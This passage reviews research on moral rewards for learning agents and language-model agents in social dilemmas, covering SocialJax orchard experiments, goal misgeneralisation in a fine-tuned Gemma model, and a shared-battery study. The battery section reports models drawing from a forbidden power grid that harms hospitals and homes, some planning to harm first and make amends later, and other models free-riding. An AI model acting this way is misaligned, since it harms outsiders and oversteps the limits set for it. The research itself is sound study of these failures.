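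Partner choice therefore helps cooperators only if other agents want to meet them. The anti-utilitarian agents avoided the deontological agents because their cooperation raised the total payoff, and the deontological agents also avoided one another. Deontological agents made up half of their population but received fewer than half of the choices at the end of training. In a population with a selfish majority, selfish agents did not become unpopular, even though they often defected. Tennant and colleagues warn that introducing deontological agents of this kind risks promoting antisocial agents.

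All 16 agents learned together from the first episode, so the study tests how moral rewards work in different mixtures of agents. It does not show how an agent trained among cooperators would act towards an aggressive agent it had not trained with.

### Strangers in the orchard

Melting Pot, a benchmark that Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how well trained agents cope with partners they have not met. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first standardised benchmark for learning agents in social dilemmas that unfold over many steps. Few researchers can easily run Melting Pot, because training may need more than 1,000 processors. A billion steps of a simple two-player game took about 150 hours with one common software library and 1,300 hours with another.

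Guo and colleagues rebuilt nine environments, mostly from Melting Pot, to run on graphics processors, which reduced those 150 hours to three. Three of the nine are versions of the apple orchard. Most of their agents used PPO, the policy-gradient method from the donation-box experiments, instead of Q-learning. In one set of experiments, agents exchanged part of their rewards, so the value to an agent of an apple picked by another ranged from nothing to the full value of an apple it picked itself.

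| Mean return, by the value of another agent's apple | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open orchard | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Two rooms with one entrance each | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Two rooms with two entrances each | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |

Agents that valued others' apples as much as their own earned about six times as much as selfish agents in the open orchard, and about five times as much on the other two maps. Selfish agents left fewer than two apples on the map on average, while agents that shared all their rewards left between 18 and 24. The amount of sharing needed depended on the map. A quarter share had almost no effect in the open orchard but more than doubled the return where each room had a single entrance. A designer who chose a quarter share for the map with single-entrance rooms and then removed the walls would lose nearly all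 the benefit.

Rewarding agents for equal shares did not protect the apples. Guo and colleagues also tested a method called social value orientation, which penalises an agent when the ratio between the others' average reward and its own departs from a target. Returns in the three orchards were 68, 75 and 72 when the target was equal shares, and 80, 81 and 77 when it favoured the agent itself. Agents can share equally and still strip an orchard. Returns rose above 200 only when the target gave others much more than the agent itself.

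In another experiment, closer to a meeting between strangers, Guo and colleagues combined agents trained on a shared reward with agents trained selfishly and measured their returns over 30 episodes. In the open orchard, a single selfish agent severely reduced the others' returns because it took the last apple in each patch and nothing grew back. The cooperative agents had learned to leave apples on the trees, and they tended to hold back even more when a selfish agent was present. This left the apples to the agent that would destroy the patches, as happens at the pond when an agent shares with the new neighbour.

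When the orchard had two rooms with one entrance each, it took more than one selfish agent to do severe damage, because a lone one stripped its own room but then had to find the way into the other. In experiments by Perolat and colleagues, similar walls let agents shut one another out, so walls can make exclusion easier while also limiting damage to the resource.

Xu and colleagues tested their α-fair agents in the SocialJax versions of the orchard and CleanUp. In the orchard, the agents seemed to harvest slightly more than agents trained to maximise the total, and an earlier method based on proportional fairness did about as well as the better of the two α-fair versions. In CleanUp, the gain was minimal and the earlier method seemed to do better. Training became unstable when α exceeded 1, because the score then depended heavily on whichever agents were learning worst. These are among the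 most recent harvesting results, but the main experiments included no outside agents with other objectives, and the method requires agents to see the full state of the environment.

### Why a larger group may need a larger reward

Adding agents can make a well-chosen reward ineffective even if no agent changes its behaviour. In a *public goods game*, each player decides how much to pay into a common pool, and the experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they paid in.

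Suppose the multiplier is 1.5. With two players, a player gets back 0.75 of each token they contribute and loses 0.25, so a moral bonus of 0.3 per token makes contributing worthwhile. With ten players, the contributor gets back only 0.15 and loses 0.85, so the same bonus is far too small. In both cases, the group gains half a token from each token contributed.

The designer could give each agent the group's total reward, which makes contributing worthwhile at any group size. But Guo and colleagues describe how an agent then has trouble learning which of its own actions helped, and may do nothing while others earn the reward for it. In CleanUp, agents did best when another's reward counted half as much as their own, with a mean return of 1,780, compared with 970 when it counted equally.

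### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

An agent may also fail in a new setting because it learned a different goal that happened to match the rewarded one during training. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. It differs from reward hacking because the written reward may be correct and the agent may score well on it throughout training. The difference between the two goals appears only when circumstances change.

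Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, report a result that fits this description, although they do not use the term. Their agent was Gemma2-2b, a small language model that chose its moves by writing them. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The rewards, including a utilitarian and a deontological one, resembled those of their Q-learners.

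The models learned to follow these rewards, and a moral reward could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training. Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other two-player games. Some of the moral strategies carried over, but the model with the utilitarian reward kept cooperating even where defecting would have produced a larger total payoff.

The model could not have learned from the training game whether to raise the total payoff or always cooperate, because both rules lead to the same move every time. With the payoffs from the population study, cooperating raises the total from 4 to 6 if the partner cooperates, and from 2 to 4 if the partner defects. Suppose a new game pays each player 4 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation. A utilitarian agent should defect with a partner that defects, but an agent that has learned to always cooperate will still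 cooperate.

A simpler possible explanation is that a small model may not properly account for payoffs it has not seen before. In either case, training on one game did not produce a reliably utilitarian model. A designer could reduce the problem by training on several games, including some in which cooperation is harmful.

A Q-table avoids this failure only because it has no learned value for states the agent has never visited. A DQN generalises to such states, so it could misgeneralise in the same way.

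### How far moral fine-tuning carries over

*MoralReason* and *Pedagogical Games* reach different conclusions about whether language models can carry moral behaviour from one setting to another. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that Tennant and colleagues did not prove that a moral framework had generalised, because they trained their models for too many steps and tested them on games too similar to the training game. It also criticises training that rewards only the final choice, because the reasoning behind that choice remains hard to interpret. The utilitarian model's failure supports this criticism, since a model can choose correctly in one game for a reason that makes it choose wrongly in another.

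*Pedagogical Games* reports a more demanding test, in which researchers used moral rewards to fine-tune a language model on games that contained only numbers and no moral language. The model then took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in interactive environments with unrelated content. This reduction would be hard to explain if the model had learned only to cooperate in matrix games.

The improvement appeared after training on repeated public goods games but not after two-player reciprocity games, and only when the difficulty of the training environment matched the model's ability. The two-player result is a reason for caution about the many studies that train moral agents in pairs. A fishery is more like a public goods game, because each user affects everyone else. But 35 per cent was the largest reduction in harmful actions, and such a reduction does not by itself show that a model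 would share a resource fairly or avoid depleting it.

### Language models that received only instructions

Most studies that give language-model agents a shared resource use already trained models and describe the situation in a prompt. Any restraint comes from the model's earlier training and the wording of the prompt. The studies do not train the model further when it depletes the resource, so they cannot show whether moral rewards work.

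The best-known example is GovSim (Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, 2024), in which agents could communicate while managing a common resource. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) reports that the agents often overused the resource and that Piatti and colleagues treat communication as the main driver of cooperation. The models tested in GovSim are now several generations old.

Later studies varied the incentives and the groups. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language-model agents in dilemmas where a moral norm conflicts with the payoffs, against opponents with different behaviours. It also notes earlier evidence that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but leave a model open to exploitation, as Q-learners with moral rewards had been. Also in 2025, David Piedrahita and colleagues reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length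 before answering, became free-riders in public goods games.

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents: The Illusion of Alignment in LLM Societies* (2026) used groups of ten in a public goods game with a multiplier of 3. If all ten agents contribute their 10 tokens, each ends the round with 30, but a single free-rider would end it with 37. The researchers varied the proportion of "anchor" agents in the group, whether agents could see what each agent had done, and whether they knew when the game would end. As its title indicates, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) used larger groups.

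### The shared battery

Mohammadi and Yavari's own experiment includes exclusion, resource damage and harm to outsiders. Four copies of the same language model have to survive for 13 turns, and each uses one unit of power a turn. An agent can draw up to 5 units a turn from a shared battery or give some of its own power to another agent. It can also take 10 units from a power grid that supplies hospitals and homes. The prompt states that using the grid is forbidden and directly harms people, but nothing stops an agent from doing it.

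The researchers ran 570 simulations with 11 models and three levels of resources. Even when power was scarce, all four agents could survive if each drew 2.5 units from the battery. With more power, they could survive without using any shared resource.

The models differed widely in how often they used the grid. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used it. Qwen 2.5 72B used it an average of 19.7 times per simulation when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce, out of a possible 52 turns. Its use when power was plentiful is especially informative because the agents did not need the power to survive. Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of five of the 11 models.

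Agents almost never gave one another power. In typical runs without moral feedback, they emptied the shared battery within two turns and then relied on the grid. The models that avoided the grid also managed the battery poorly, and only about half of their agents survived. They refused to harm people but did not learn to share. They had no opportunity to learn, because nobody updated the models between turns or simulations.

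Mohammadi and Yavari then tried to imitate guilt and satisfaction in two of the worst-behaved models. Using the grid raised an agent's "cortisol" score, and once the score passed a threshold, the agent read that it felt guilty and wanted to make amends. Helping others raised an "endorphin" score in the same way. In one version, the agent also kept a written memory of its past guilt. For comparison, the researchers put the same moral and emotional directions into the prompt from the start.

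| Uses of the grid per 100 turns survived | No moral feedback | Directions in the prompt | Guilt feedback | Feedback and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, plentiful power | 47 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, medium | 65 | 14 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce | 69 | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, plentiful power | 37 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, medium | 53 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, scarce | 60 | 40 | 13 | 8 |

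Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that the feedback works far better than the prompt alone, but their figures clearly support this only for Qwen when power was scarce. In the other five rows, the prompt did about as well as feedback without memory, or better. Memory helped in every row. In the scarce setting, some agents that had the directions from the start planned to use the grid first and make up for it later, which the researchers call transactional morality.

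The guilt score resembles a moral reward, but a penalty changes a Q-learner's value estimates, whereas the language model is only given a sentence about guilt. Removing that sentence and the written memory would leave the model the same as before. The results therefore concern how a model acts when it is given moral information. All four agents were also copies of one model, so none interacted with an unfamiliar kind of partner.

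No one has yet combined the two lines of research on language models. Tennant and colleagues trained models with moral rewards but tested them on games without a resource that could run out. GovSim and the shared-battery study included such a resource, but their models were not trained with moral rewards. Similarly, the experiments on learning agents that share resources, which involved thrown berries, the power grid and the donation boxes, report no test in which agents stop learning after training and then face strangers who take too much.
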